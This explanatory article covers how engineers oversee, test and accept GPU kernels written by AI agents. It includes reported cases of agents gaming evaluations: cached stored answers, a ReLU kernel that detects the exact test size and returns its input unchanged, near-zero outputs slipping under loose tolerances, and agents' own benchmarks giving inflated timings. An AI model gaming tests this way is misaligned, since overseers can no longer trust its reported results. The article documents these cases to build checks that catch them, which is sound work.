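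The team's published algorithm includes the plateau check but doesn't define how long a plateau has to be. One way to set the length is to use the success rate of rounds when the search is going well. If each round has a chance r of improving the kernel, independently of the others, the chance of w failures in a row is (1 − r)^w. With r at 5%, the chance of 50 failures in a row is 8%, so a run of that length is a reasonable warning. With r at 2%, as might happen once the easy gains are gone, the chance is 36%, and it falls to 5% only after about 150 rounds. The legal-documents company's rule of 50 rounds is therefore sensible in the first week but would produce many false alarms later. If the kernel is already close to the hardware's speed limit, a plateau is a reason to stop the run rather than ask for help.

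The engineer can also look in without an alarm. If the agent takes a wrong turn every m minutes on average and each look takes c minutes, looking in every √(2cm) minutes minimises the total time lost, provided that the engineer always spots the problem. For example, if the agent takes a wrong turn every eight hours and each look takes 15 minutes, the engineer should look in every two hours. Few people would do this at night, so the automatic check is useful.

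A slower kernel isn't enough reason for the engineer to interrupt the agent, because a redesign like the Gated DeltaNet one may need hours of work before it makes the kernel faster. The engineer could ask the agent how fast it expects the new design to become and by when, and interrupt only if the kernel isn't that fast by then.

### Who should lead

Baidu and Intellifusion let the agents lead and had people correct them. Three experiments outside kernel work compared this kind of arrangement with others.

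In *Human Strategic Steering Improves Performance of Interactive Optimization* (2020), Colella, Daee and colleagues asked 21 people to help a Bayesian optimiser find the highest point of a curve. Only the people could see the curve. In each round the optimiser chose a position and the person gave a height for it, which didn't have to be the true one. Someone who saw the optimiser settling on a minor peak could exaggerate a height to draw it towards an unexplored part of the curve.

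Chan, Liao and colleagues (2022), in *Investigating Positive and Negative Qualities of Human-in-the-Loop Optimization*, asked 40 novice designers to tune four settings of a virtual hand so that users could touch targets in virtual reality quickly and accurately. Half chose the settings themselves and had up to an hour. The other half tested 40 designs proposed by a Bayesian optimiser, then picked their favourites from the best ones.

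In *Cooperative Design Optimization through Natural Language Interaction* (Niwa, Yoshida and colleagues, 2025), 18 people with interface design experience tuned three web pages, each with five settings and two goals. Each person worked once by hand, once with an optimiser that made all the choices, and once with an optimiser they could steer by typing requests. In the steered version, the optimiser produced eight candidates, and a language model picked the one that best matched the request and explained its choice.

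| Experiment | Performance | Workload | Sense of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colella and colleagues | People steering the optimiser beat the optimiser alone, and their scores rose faster | Not measured | Not measured |
| Chan and colleagues | Optimiser-driven designs had smaller errors (1.5 cm against 2.2 cm), with no significant difference in speed | The optimiser reduced mental demand and effort, but the work took 78 minutes instead of 52 | Lower with the optimiser |
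| Niwa and colleagues | The optimiser alone did best; steering did not significantly beat working by hand | Not measured in this comparison | Higher with steering than with the optimiser alone, and similar to working by hand |

Steering produced better results than the optimiser in the 2020 experiment and worse results in the 2025 one, most likely because the participants knew different things. Colella and colleagues' participants could see the answer and only had to communicate it. Niwa and colleagues used formulas in place of real user tests, so experience with real users may not have helped designers much in finding the best settings. A kernel engineer's situation is between these two, and they can contribute most when they know something the measurements don't contain, such as which inputs will arrive next month.

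Even when people could see the answer, they needed to understand the optimiser to steer it well. In a small pilot, Colella and colleagues found that people steered much less well when they couldn't see its predictions and uncertainty. In the main study, two of the 21 participants did worse than the optimiser alone. One said they hadn't understood the task, and the other had sometimes answered at random. An engineer shouldn't copy the method by entering false timings, because the harness uses those timings to choose the best kernel. A prior can steer the search in the same direction without falsifying the timings.

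In Chan and colleagues' study, people who led their own search fully tested about 12 designs on average, while the optimiser's group tested 40 and took 50% longer. That group's smaller errors may come from the extra measurements as well as from better choices.

The designers who worked alone also got stuck. They tried 271 designs on average, mostly in quick informal tests, but covered less of the design space than the optimiser did with 40. Some said they had spent most of their time fine-tuning. Luo and colleagues saw the same stall in their agents, so getting stuck on small tweaks is not limited to language models. A Bayesian optimiser is less prone to it because its formula rewards trying unfamiliar settings. Chan and colleagues suggest letting the optimiser run in the background and offer an alternative when a designer spends too long in a well-explored area, which reverses the roles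 in Baidu's plateau check.

Less control had a drawback that measurements of speed and accuracy don't show. Two designers in the optimiser's group said the AI had taken the lead and should take responsibility for the result. That attitude would be a problem in an engineer who has to repair the kernel later.

In the 2025 experiment, 12 of the 18 people preferred the steered version, although it performed worse than the optimiser alone. Niwa and colleagues suggest that the steered version performed worse because the language model chose the candidate that fitted the request, which wasn't always the one the optimiser rated highest. Very specific requests often failed because none of the eight candidates matched them, and some people got better results once they described the outcome they wanted and left the settings to the system.

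In a second study, 12 other people compared typed requests with an earlier tool in which users mark regions that the optimiser must avoid. Typing took less mental effort but gave people less sense of control, and the two tools did not differ significantly in performance or trust. Some participants couldn't tell whether the system was following their requests. Across both studies, 170 of the 187 requests described a desired outcome and 31 mentioned a particular setting.

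In kernel tuning, this supports letting engineers type a request such as "concentrate on texts above 100,000 tokens" when they have a goal but no exact settings in mind. A limit that the agent must never break should still go into the software, where the engineer can see that it applies.

### Consulting an expert when the search is uncertain

*CGAS* (2026) describes a search for kernel settings that stays within an expert's constraints and brings in the expert when it is uncertain. This is very close to what Yu and colleagues called for in their survey, but the paper is an anonymous draft with a placeholder where the conference's name should be. It appears on the website of computer scientist Iddo Drori. In *Verifiable Automated Scientific Research by Agent Teams on Open Problems at Scale*, Drori, Skoutnev and colleagues describe a project in which teams of AI agents researched and wrote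 papers on 317 open problems. One of those problems is combining "agentic exploration with human expertise in kernel generation", which CGAS addresses, so AI agents almost certainly wrote the draft.

That isn't a reason to dismiss it, but the experiments are weak evidence whoever wrote them, because the GPU was a simulated A100 and the experts were programs that already knew good settings.

The search covers nine settings with 230,400 combinations and chooses the settings one at a time. For each setting, it picks the value with the highest

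X + k√(ln N ÷ n) + b,

where X is the average score of kernels with that value, n is how often the search has tried it, N is how often it has faced this choice, and k controls how much it explores. The second term favours values it has rarely tried. The last term, b, is the expert's preference, which the measurements can outweigh. Hard constraints remove values completely.

After each batch of trials, CGAS calculates an uncertainty for every setting and prompts the expert to review those above 0.3. It takes the average score for each value of a setting, then divides the standard deviation of those averages by their mean. This is a poor measure of uncertainty because it shows how much the setting affects performance, not how uncertain the best value is. If three tile widths average 5, 10 and 15 trillion operations per second, the result is 0.41, so CGAS would prompt the expert about tile width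 even after a thousand measurements had shown that the third was best.

The draft describes uncertainty falling as the expert gives feedback, but its own uncertainty figures rise for six of the nine settings. Eight settings are above the threshold in the first round and eight in the last, so the expert would get no fewer questions as the search went on.

The simulated experts' help didn't speed up the search either. With or without it, the search needed about 21 trials on average to find a kernel above 19 trillion operations per second. Five expert rules removed 85% of the combinations and raised the average speed of randomly chosen kernels from 8.04 to 12.33 trillion operations per second. But the fifth rule, which required tiles to be at least 16 deep, lowered the average from 12.75 to 12.33. It excluded the fastest kernels in the draft's comparison of tile depths, which had a depth of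 8.

*CGAS* therefore provides no evidence that consulting an expert improves a kernel. The idea is still worth testing on a real GPU, with real engineers and a better trigger for questions. For each choice, the search could estimate the chance that another option would perform better and the time the expert's answer would save, as in the rule for asking. It would then ask about a new design that it had tried only twice, but not about a well-measured tile width.

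## Accepting a kernel nobody has read line by line

On Friday the agent submits its final candidate for the week, a 900-line attention kernel that is 1.4 times as fast as the current one, according to the agent's log. Reading that much GPU code closely would take the engineer more than the six hours available, so the engineer has to rely on tests to decide whether to accept it. Compile-time checks and formal proofs help where they apply, but the proofs that Zhang, Nie and colleagues describe don't cover speed or rounding errors, and the rounding errors have to be checked by testing.

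### The acceptance procedure

The checks need to be done in a fixed order because each one relies on those before it. For example, a fast time means little if the agent could have changed the test.

| Step | Setting for the attention kernel | What it catches |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Freeze the tests and the reference | The agent can't write to either | A better score from an easier test |
| 2. Compile in the target environment | The same GPU, driver and software versions as in production | A kernel that works only on the agent's machine |
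| 3. Check outputs on fresh inputs | New data in every trial, including negative, large and tiny values | Stored answers and shortcuts |
| 4. Time it against the old kernel | Both kernels in one session, taking turns | Differences between sessions |
| 5. Run every workload | All 40, with no missing results | Gains on a few convenient sizes |
| 6. Look for regressions | No length range more than 2% slower; peak memory recorded | An average that hides a loss |
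| 7. Repeat suspicious cases | At least 200 more trials for each | Rare errors and lucky timings |
| 8. Approve or reject | One named engineer | Problems that no test covers |

Before freezing the tests, the engineer should try them on kernels of known quality. Agarwal, Garg and Singhal (2026), in *How Much of a Real Workload Can LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Actually Reach?*, report ten errors in their own measurements over 19 experiments. Running a correct, hand-written kernel through the whole pipeline exposed four of them. Two of the ten errors hid real gains. In one case, three correct kernels seemed wrong by about 140% because the test gave them different random weights from the reference.

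Broken kernels are just as useful for testing a verifier. Shah and Shrestha (2026) wrote 19 of them for *A Contract-Grade Verifier for LLM-Generated GPU Kernels*, and their verifier has to reject every one and still accept a correct kernel. For the attention kernel, the engineer could start with three broken versions: one that returns zeros, one that returns a stored answer and one that skips the last, partly filled tile.

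Passing an evaluator doesn't guarantee that a kernel will run in the target environment. One kernel in Chen and colleagues' experiments passed the official evaluator on every workload. When they retested the published version, it did not launch on any of the 19 workloads, because the launch code supplied 27 parameters and the kernel required 36.

In *Harness Engineering for LLM-Driven GPU Kernel Generation*, Baidu's team did not let agents use an incomplete run as evidence for promotion, and the harness retried workloads that failed because of infrastructure problems. If incomplete runs counted, a kernel that crashes on the longest text could get a better average because its slowest case would be missing.

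### How a speedup can be false

The stored-answer trick made some of Intellifusion's early kernels appear more than 1,000 times faster. The rules that Luo and colleagues wrote afterwards allow a cache if it would also work in production, but the agent must report times with and without stored results separately. A test harness can block the trick by using new data in every repetition. *RealisticTritonBench* (2026) describes a broader test that runs the kernel inside a complete AI framework. Later calculations in the framework use each result immediately, so a stale result soon makes the model's answers wrong.

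Other shortcuts exploit the kind of data used in the test. ReLU, a common step in neural networks, replaces negative numbers with zero. KernelBench tests it on random numbers between 0 and 1, which ReLU leaves unchanged. *KernelBench-Verified* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a ReLU kernel by GPT-5.5 that checks whether the input has exactly the size used in the test and, if so, returns it unchanged. The kernel passed the correctness check and scored a 374-fold speedup.

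The kernel calculates ReLU correctly for all other sizes, so trying more sizes would not have exposed it, but changing the sign of the test data did. Zhang, Yu and colleagues now repeat each test with the inputs multiplied by 3, by 0.01 and by −1. This also catches honest mistakes. One kernel calculated a variance by subtracting two nearly equal numbers, and its error rose from below 0.0001 on the original inputs to 0.236 on inputs three times as large.

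Simple arithmetic would also have exposed the ReLU kernel. The input has 4,096 × 393,216 numbers of four bytes each, so a real kernel has to read 6.4 GB and write 6.4 GB. The H200 GPU used in the test can move 4.8 TB per second, so this takes at least 2.7 milliseconds. A speedup of 374 could be real only if PyTorch had taken at least a second.

A large speedup alone is not a reliable sign that something is wrong with a kernel. Intellifusion's token-picking kernel had a real speedup of up to 5,366 times over plain PyTorch, on texts so short that it could skip the scoring. Comparing a new kernel's time with the hardware's limit is safer.

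False speedups of a believable size are harder to spot. One example is softmax, whose weights add up to 1 in each row. In one KernelBench task a row has 393,216 numbers, so the average weight is about 0.0000025. The tolerance is 0.01, so an output of all zeros would pass. Agarwal and colleagues found two kernels that benefited from this:

- One scored 283 and had filled in only 0.3% of its output. They investigated because a speedup that large was physically impossible.
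- The other scored 1.74. It normalised blocks of 1,024 numbers instead of whole rows, so each row added up to 384. They treated it as their best result for two days.

They now also measure the error relative to the size of the output,

‖ŷ − y‖ ÷ ‖y‖,

where y is the reference output, ŷ is the kernel's output, and ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of squares. They accept values below 0.02. An output of all zeros scores exactly 1, however small the correct numbers are.

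The legal-documents company's tolerance of 0.01 has the same weakness. An attention kernel averages the values of all the tokens in a text. If a test uses random values with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the equally weighted average of 100,000 of them is typically around 1/√100,000, or 0.003. More than 99% of the numbers in an all-zero output would then be within tolerance, and a checker that allows a few mismatches would pass it. The engineer should add the relative check, especially for the long texts that matter most.

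These tricks are common enough to plan for. Lin, Modi and colleagues (2026, *SOL-ExecBench*) ran an optimising agent on a new NVIDIA benchmark and flagged 14.5% of the agent's submissions for gaming the evaluation.

### Faster than what?

Many false speedups involve no trick. By default, KernelBench times PyTorch with ordinary 32-bit arithmetic. One line of code switches PyTorch to TF32, a mode that runs 32-bit matrix multiplications on the GPU's much faster matrix units with slightly less precision. A generated kernel that only turns on TF32 looks very fast against the default, but anyone could get the same speed by adding that line to the PyTorch code.

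Zhang, Yu and colleagues tested seven models with TF32 switched on and the extra input tests added. The average speedup of the best model, GPT-5.5, fell from 1.43 to 0.88, so its correct kernels were typically slower than PyTorch. No model averaged above 1 at any of the three difficulty levels. On tasks that combine several operations, the fairer baseline with TF32 on was enough to cut GPT-5.5's speedup from 1.67 to 0.88, and the extra tests lowered it only slightly further, to 0.85. Most of the apparent gain on these tasks came from a slow baseline, and very little came from cheating.

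Models can write fast kernels despite these averages. GPT-5.5 still beat PyTorch on 53% of the tasks. Its speedup on the combined tasks was 1.63 with 16-bit numbers, for which PyTorch uses the matrix units by default. Each model also wrote its kernels in one go, without measuring and revising them as a tuning agent does. Agarwal and colleagues compared 16-bit kernels with the fastest of three baselines and verified speedups by the newer GPT-5.6 on 22 of 56 tasks, with a median of 1.235.

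The baseline also has to be timed in the same session as the new kernel. Chen and colleagues timed the same contest kernel at 209.5 microseconds in one batch and 124.9 in another. Their agent's kernel took 158.5 microseconds in the first batch, making it 1.32 times as fast as the contest kernel there. It would have seemed 27% slower if they had used the contest kernel's time from the other batch.

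Lin and colleagues reduce such differences by locking the GPU's clock speed, clearing its cache and running each candidate in a separate process. Improvised timing code can reintroduce them. Agarwal and colleagues once withdrew a real result because their timing loop paused between trials, which let the GPU's clock slow down.

The finalist needs new timings, even if the old ones were careful, because the agent picked it for those old timings. Suppose 300 candidates are all exactly as fast as the current kernel, and timings vary with a standard deviation of 1%. The luckiest of the 300 will look nearly 3% faster. That luck won't carry over, so timing it again removes the bias. Three of the speedups that Agarwal and colleagues recorded disappeared on retiming.

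Regressions need the same treatment. With that much noise, a single comparison of two kernels has a standard deviation of about 1.4%, so a length range that seems 2.5% slower may not be. Ten comparisons reduce the uncertainty to about 0.45%, which is enough to apply a 2% limit. The engineer should also look at the spread of the times. One of Chen and colleagues' kernels took from 63 to 122 microseconds on the same input in different rounds, and the median alone would not show this variation.

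### What ordinary correctness tests miss

Many kernel benchmarks check a few random inputs of one size. Shah and Shrestha applied stricter tests to 2,638 kernels that a public system had already accepted and found at least one fault in 62.1% of them. In 39.5%, the fault did not depend on the choice of tolerance.

The most common fault involved NaN ("not a number") and infinity, the special values that a computer produces when a calculation breaks down. When an input contained them, many kernels returned ordinary numbers where PyTorch would have passed the special values on. Without this test, the 39.5% falls to 8.7% and the 62.1% to 42.9%. The fault matters more to a company that trains models, which needs those values as an early warning, than to one that only runs them to answer questions, which may never see such values. The kernels came from a set of examples for training another model,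 so the rates may not apply to today's best agents.

A more general problem is that a kernel can work at one input size and fail at others. Of the kernels that Shah and Shrestha could test at other sizes, 18.1% failed. *The Correctness Illusion in LLM-Generated GPU Kernels* (2026) attributes such failures to mistakes such as mishandling the edge of a tile, which cause no errors at the tested size. Its test varies the inputs and compares the results with high-precision arithmetic. The test caught all nine faulty kernels in a set of 24 and passed the other 15, though the researchers had planted the faults themselves.

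### Errors that three trials miss

Baidu's token-picking kernel has to match the reference's choices exactly. It passed the standard evaluation of three random trials on each of 128 workloads, but after the team submitted it, the contest's own check found errors on two workloads. Under the contest's rules, an error on any workload reduces a kernel's score to zero.

The team then ran the two workloads again, and three trials of each still showed nothing wrong. In 200 trials, one workload failed three times and the other never did. An earlier version of the kernel failed six times in 100 trials. An even earlier, more conservative version made no errors in 1,206 trials, and the team kept it as a fallback.

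If an error appears in a fraction p of trials, the chance that n independent trials all miss it is (1 − p)^n.

| Trials | Chance of missing a 1% error | Chance of missing a 0.1% error |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 97% | 99.7% |
| 200 | 13% | 82% |
| 300 | 5% | 74% |
| 3,000 | almost none | 5% |

Baidu's kernel failed in 1.5% of the repeated trials, so a three-trial check of that workload would have missed the error about 96% of the time.

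A clean test record only puts an upper limit on the likely error rate. After n trials without a failure, the engineer can be about 95% confident that the error rate is below 3/n. The fallback's 1,206 trials were split evenly between the two workloads, so the limit for each is 3/603, or 0.5%. At that rate, a kernel that runs a million times a day could be wrong 5,000 times a day.

When the cause of an error is known, testing for it directly is faster than running more trials. The token-picking kernel can select the wrong token when two are nearly tied for the last place in the selection. If its scores can be off by up to ε in either direction, the selection is certain to be right only when the lowest selected score beats the highest rejected one by more than 2ε. For example, if scores of 7.30 and 7.26 can each be off by 0.03, the kernel may swap them. The engineer can create such near-ties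 and test them in a few seconds.

Real data may contain more near-ties than random data. Legal documents repeat whole clauses, and repeated text could easily produce similar scores. The formula can't account for this, because it is valid only if the trials resemble production. Chen and colleagues found that three published kernels for the same operation rounded their scores to 16 bits before choosing, and failed a strict test on 9 of 18 input configurations.

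Running hundreds of trials on every candidate would slow the search too much, so Baidu's team kept the three-trial check for the search and added long reruns for suspicious cases. The legal company needs to run 200 trials on each of 40 workloads only once a week. Even at one second per trial, these 8,000 trials take just over two hours and can run unattended.

### Checks the agent writes for itself

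A capable agent can write its own tests. Chen and colleagues told their agent to make sure the kernel was correct and suggested how to set the tolerance, but nothing stopped it from finishing with a kernel that failed. They then retested every kernel independently.

| Model | Passed, four main operators | Passed, seven other operators |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | 11 of 12 | 1 of 3 |
| Opus 5 | 9 of 12 | 4 of 7 |
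| Fable 5.1 | 12 of 12 | 22 of 26 |

Fable 5.1 had no failures on the main operators. On the other operators, a team that relied on the agent's own tests would have accepted four bad kernels out of 26, or 15%. Across all the models, the failures included inaccurate results, missing outputs and kernels that didn't compile or run.

Chen and colleagues also ran the four main operators with a harness that enforced the official test, so a kernel that failed it could not be submitted. All 12 kernels from Opus 5 and Fable 5.1 passed the retest. Three from Opus 4.8 failed because they left out a required output, an omission the official test did not detect at the time. An enforced test can therefore still have gaps, but when the team fixes one, the fix applies to every later kernel.

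On the main operators, Fable 5.1 did equally well with and without enforcement. Chen and colleagues didn't try the enforced harness on the other seven operators, where the agent's own tests were inadequate. Enforcement would have been worthwhile there, because a harness that ran the same retest would have rejected all four bad kernels.

Agents' own timings also need checking. In two of Chen and colleagues' sessions, the agents' benchmarks gave results that were too favourable. One benchmark reused work it had cached for the same input, and the other timed the kernel on inputs the agent had generated. An agent should be free to write quick tests for its own use, but the decision to accept a kernel should rest on tests the agent can't change.

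### What a human approval adds

An engineer who sees only test results can't be more certain of a kernel's correctness than the tests allow. People approved promotions in Baidu's project, but three clean trials gave them no sign of the rare error. If the engineer only confirms that every test passed, the software could do that check instead.

The engineer's job is to notice what the tests leave out. Suppose the finalist passes every test but, according to the record, needs 6 GB more memory than the old kernel on the longest one, a text of 120,000 tokens. The engineer knows that a new customer will arrive next month with files of 180,000 tokens. The extra memory grows in proportion to length, so these files would need 9 GB more. The GPU has only 8 GB to spare, so the kernel would crash on them. Extra memory use is common. In Zhang, Yu and colleagues' tests, 28% of GPT-5.5's correct kernels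 had higher peak memory use than PyTorch.

A person may also reject a correct, faster kernel if the operation takes up too little of the total running time for the gain to justify code that is hard to repair. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that generated kernels could realistically improve the total speed of a language model with 70 billion parameters by only about 1.3%, because most of the time goes to operations that experts have already optimised.

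The engineer can also read some of the 900 lines without reading them all. A quick search for stored results, calls to other libraries and conditions on input size covers many known tricks. In the ReLU kernel, the line that compared the input's size with the exact size used in the test would have looked odd to anyone who saw it.

Other models can do some of this reading. Zhang, Yu and colleagues had two models inspect the 453 kernels that were still faster than PyTorch after the stricter tests. Both models flagged the same six. The researchers read those six and found that four exploited the test and two were legitimate optimisations for a fixed size. Nobody knows how many tricks both models missed, and one of the two, GPT-5.5, had written some of the kernels.

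### Limits, fallback, maintenance and rollback

The engineer should ask for four more things before approving the kernel.

*Input limits.* *Kernel Contracts* (2026) argues that a kernel comes with an implicit claim that it works for every input size it accepts, not just the sizes in the benchmark. The agent should therefore state which lengths, number formats and head sizes the kernel supports, and the program should check inputs against these limits before each call. The finalist's length limit should be 120,000 tokens until someone tests it on longer texts.

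Inputs outside the new kernel's limits should fall back to the old kernel. The tests need to cover both sides of the boundary, such as texts of 120,000 and 120,001 tokens, because a mistake in the limit check would send inputs to the wrong kernel.

The engineer can test whether the kernel is maintainable by making a small change without the agent's help, such as supporting a different head size. If that takes more than an afternoon, an urgent repair would be difficult. Simpler code can also be faster. A redesign of one of Baidu's operations more than tripled its average speed and replaced a table of 40 special cases with a single default path and an exception for 15 very small inputs.

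*Rollback.* The old kernel should stay installed, with a setting that switches back to it without a new release. The company can start by sending 1% of its traffic through both kernels and comparing the results. If that is 2,000 requests a day, an error that affects one request in 1,000 has an 86% chance of appearing on the first day. The engineer should also practise switching back once before launch, because the new kernel may store keys and values in a layout the old one can't read, and conversations in progress would then fail.

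## Measuring whether expert guidance improves the result

The engineer spends many hours on the new attention kernel, writing limits, reading rationales, redirecting the agent and checking finalists. An agent given only a goal and a list of requirements might have produced a kernel that was just as good. Published comparisons are mixed. Guided kernels were about four times as fast as automatic ones in one comparison, but in another, a harness built by experts made no clear difference on some tasks.

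### Five things to measure

A comparison that reports only speed can't settle the question, because an expert may accept a slightly slower kernel in return for fewer failures. A fair comparison needs five measurements:

- *Speed*: how many times as fast as the old kernel the final one is, averaged over the workloads.
- *Correctness*: the share of runs whose final kernel passes tests that the agent didn't write and can't see.
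- *Expert time*: all the hours people spend, including writing rules and reading reports.
- *Compute*: the tokens and GPU time for the whole search, including failed attempts.
- *Control*: how reliably the expert can rule an outcome in or out.

Red Hat's *From hand-tuned to generated* (2026) compares ways of producing Triton kernels on correctness, performance, portability, and the time spent on tuning and engineering. Few comparisons of kernel agents report that time.

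To measure control, the engineer lists requirements before the run, then calculates the share that the final kernels meet. A requirement can be something the kernels must do, such as work on texts of 180,000 tokens, or something they must not do, such as call an outside library. If the engineer wrote the list after the run, they could leave out any requirements the kernels failed to meet.

The *delivered speedup* combines speed and correctness in one number. It is the geometric mean of the speedups over all runs, where a run counts as 1 if its final kernel fails its tests, because the old kernel then stays in service. If half of an agent's kernels fail and the rest are 1.5 times as fast, its delivered speedup is √1.5, or about 1.22. An agent whose kernels all pass and are 1.3 times as fast is the better choice.

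Expert hours are harder to compare with speed, but money gives a rough exchange rate. If a company spends K a week running the old kernel, a kernel S times as fast does the same work for K/S. Raising the speedup from S₀ to S₁ therefore saves

K × (1/S₀ − 1/S₁)

a week. If K is $6,000, going from 1.3 to 1.4 saves about $330. Ten more hours of an engineer's time at $100 an hour would pay for themselves in three weeks, provided the company can actually rent fewer GPUs.

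### Baidu's guided and automatic kernels

*Harness Engineering for LLM-Driven GPU Kernel Generation* (July 2026) compares kernels from Baidu's guided workflow with kernels from a fully automatic one. Both sets went through the same final evaluation on the same workloads. The table shows speedups in average running time over FlashInfer, the kernel library that supplied the contest's baselines.

| Operation | Guided | Automatic | Guided ÷ automatic |
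|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse attention | 29.68 | 14.54 | 2.0 |
| Token picking | 18.05 | 3.81 | 4.7 |
| Gated DeltaNet, reading a prompt | 13.70 | 1.03 | 13.2 |
| Mixture-of-experts | 1.62 | 0.27 | 6.1 |
| Gated DeltaNet, writing new tokens | 1.12 | 0.83 | 1.3 |

(A mixture-of-experts layer sends each token through only a few of its many sub-networks.) The guided kernels were about four times as fast in the geometric mean. On two operations, the automatic kernels were slower than the library they were meant to beat. The guided figure of 18.05 needs a caveat because the token-picking kernel behind it later gave wrong answers in 3 of 200 trials.

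The two workflows differed in more than human guidance. The guided one used the coding agents Codex and Claude Code, while the automatic one used LoongFlow, an evolutionary search system. The automatic searches were also very short, with 40 evaluations for mixture-of-experts, 29 for sparse attention, 20 for token picking and 10 for each Gated DeltaNet operation. Jaber and Jaber's agent would complete ten rounds in 15 minutes.

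The automatic searches appear to have stopped too early. In the logs for three of the five operations, the fastest kernel came from the last evaluation. If the mixture-of-experts search had already stopped improving, the chance of its best result coming last would be only 1 in 40. A longer search would probably have narrowed the gap, though nobody knows by how much.

A single idea can also account for much of a lead this large. One redesign more than tripled the speed of the guided prompt-reading kernel, taking it from 3.7 to 13.2 times as fast as the automatic one. Shui (2026), the lead author, describes long plateaus followed by a few big jumps in a blog post on the project. A search of ten evaluations may therefore end before the first jump.

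"Expert guidance" may also be a misleading name for what the people contributed. Shui writes that he is "not a GPU operator development expert", and much of the expertise probably came from whoever wrote the reference kernels the team collected. That is encouraging for companies without a kernel specialist, but the result provides little evidence about what a specialist's judgement would add.

### Two other contest entries

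*SyFI Team Wins CUDA Kernel Agent Contest at MLSys 2026* (Kamahori, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes a University of Washington team that used the same pair of coding agents in the contest's assisted and automatic modes. In the assisted mode, a person chose what to work on next and usually gave the instruction in a single sentence, such as "try warp specialization", but never opened the code. In the automatic mode, an agent chose the direction.

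The team came first in the automatic Gated DeltaNet category and second in the assisted one. These placings do not show whether guidance helped or hurt, because the contest ranked the two modes separately and the post gives no scores. The assisted kernel may have been faster but faced stronger competition.

Luo and colleagues beat the best assisted entry by 1.71 to 1.68. This result is also easy to misread, because the difference is less than 2% and comes from one operation, mixture-of-experts.

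More importantly, Intellifusion's people also redirected their agents, much as the Washington team did in the assisted mode, so the result does not compare guidance with no guidance. It is better evidence that people can guide an agent to a winning kernel without reading its code. This kernel also took a lot of compute, using 1.05 billion of the roughly 1.9 billion tokens the team used for its three kernels.

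### A run with only a goal

The goal-only experiments by Chen and colleagues, published in October 2026, are the strongest evidence that an agent can manage without guidance. As in the Gated DeltaNet run, the prompt sets a target speed and a few ground rules but gives no profiler instructions, kernel examples or workflow.

The resulting kernels beat open-source libraries on eight of ten operations, with average speedups ranging from 1.14× for the backward pass of attention to 2.34× for Gated DeltaNet. They were slower on the forward pass of attention (0.77×) and marginally slower on Kimi Delta Attention (0.99×), a relative of Gated DeltaNet. They also beat the fastest published kernel from a specialised agent on five of the nine operations that had one.

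But each goal-only kernel came from a session that optimised for a single *input shape*, one combination of sizes such as batch size and text length. A library kernel has to work well for many shapes, so part of the speedup comes from giving up that generality. *Achieving Extreme Efficiency through Specialized GPU Kernel Generation* (Li, Khudia and Jin) reports that Databricks' agents wrote specialised kernels for one model that were 1.8 to 5.2 times as fast as the best available in vLLM, a popular program for serving language models. It describes one of the winning kernels as safe for its own shape but not a universal replacement.

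"Goal-only" runs still use expert knowledge. The prompt explains how to set a numerical tolerance, and the model learned from human-written code in training. During the Gated DeltaNet run, the agent also consulted NVIDIA's documentation and library headers. The experiment therefore tests whether experts need to add knowledge for each new task, which is what an engineer with six hours a week cares about.

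### One shape or all of them

Comparing an agent with a library doesn't show what expert guidance adds, so Chen and colleagues also compared the goal-only prompt with an expert-built harness on the same model, Fable 5.1. The harness was their reproduction of version 0.5 of Kernel Design Agents (KDA), from an MIT lab. The harness adds an official evaluator, profiling tools, a collection of production kernel code and a two-agent workflow. LMSYS's *Agent-Assisted SGLang Development* (2026) calls KDA the winning solution of the 2026 contest.

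They ran each version in two ways. Either each run optimised a single shape, or one run had to produce a solution for every workload in an operation's official definition, which ranged from 3 workloads for the backward pass of attention to 100 for Gated DeltaNet. They timed the same three shapes per operation in every case. The references were FlashAttention-4 for the backward pass and contest kernels for the other operations.

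| Operation | One shape: goal only | One shape: harness | All shapes: goal only | All shapes: harness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention, backward pass | 1.14 | 1.28 | 0.79 | 1.18 |
| Sparse attention | 1.14 | 0.94 | 0.74 | 1.20 |
| Gated DeltaNet | 1.33 | 1.13 | 0.69 | 0.57 |
| Mixture-of-experts | 1.12 | 1.17 | 0.64 | 1.11 |
| Geometric mean | 1.18 | 1.12 | 0.71 | 0.97 |

On individual shapes, the harness and the goal-only prompt are practically tied, with each producing the faster kernel on 6 of the 12. Treating the shapes as independent gives a 95% range for the harness's effect of 17% slower to 9% faster. This rules out a large benefit but doesn't show that the harness makes kernels slower.

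When one run had to cover everything, the harness was ahead by a factor of 1.37. That figure comes from only four runs of each kind, one per operation, and the harness lost on Gated DeltaNet. But the same pattern appeared with two older models, and the harness was ahead in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and operation.

Both versions did worse when they had to cover all shapes. Chen and colleagues suggest that the model has trouble sorting shapes into groups that need different treatment, but they haven't tested this. Time may be part of the reason, since each run had the same 24-hour budget. An agent with 100 Gated DeltaNet workloads had about 14 minutes for each, while a single-shape agent had the whole day.

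This suggests that the engineer at the legal-documents company could guide the agent with little effort by sorting the 40 workloads into four or five ranges of text length and starting a separate run for each. The agent would then have the grouping it may struggle to find, but there would be more runs, and more kernels to test and maintain.

### How the advantage changes with the model

Chen and colleagues repeated the main comparison with two older Anthropic models, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5, because a harness that helps one model may not help another.

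| Model | Goal only, one shape per run | Harness, all shapes in one run | Harness's advantage when both cover all shapes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | 0.51 | 0.65 | 1.72 |
| Opus 5 | 0.67 | 0.87 | 1.30 |
| Fable 5.1 | 1.18 | 0.97 | 1.37 |

The first two columns compare different tasks, because the harness had to cover every shape and the goal-only agent didn't. In those columns, the harness leads with both older models and the goal-only prompt leads with Fable 5.1. The last column compares the two on the same task. There, the harness's advantage fell from 1.72 with Opus 4.8 to 1.30 and then rose slightly, so it has shrunk overall, with no sign that it is disappearing.

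The averages also hide some odd results. With Opus 5, the goal-only agent reached only 0.14 and 0.05 times the reference speed on two Gated DeltaNet shapes. Without that operation, its average would have been 1.03, slightly above the reference kernels. Much of the apparent improvement from Opus 5 to Fable 5.1 therefore comes from avoiding those two very slow results. With Opus 4.8, the harness's lead over the goal-only agent is 27% in one set of timings but only 5% in another.

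### Adding one thing at a time

Some parts of a complete harness may help while others hinder. Chen and colleagues added single parts to the goal-only prompt and ran Fable 5.1 on one shape from each of three operations.

| Addition | Attention, backward pass | Sparse attention | Gated DeltaNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.08 | 0.90 | 1.32 |
| An instruction to use NVIDIA's profiler | 1.28 | 1.17 | 1.65 |
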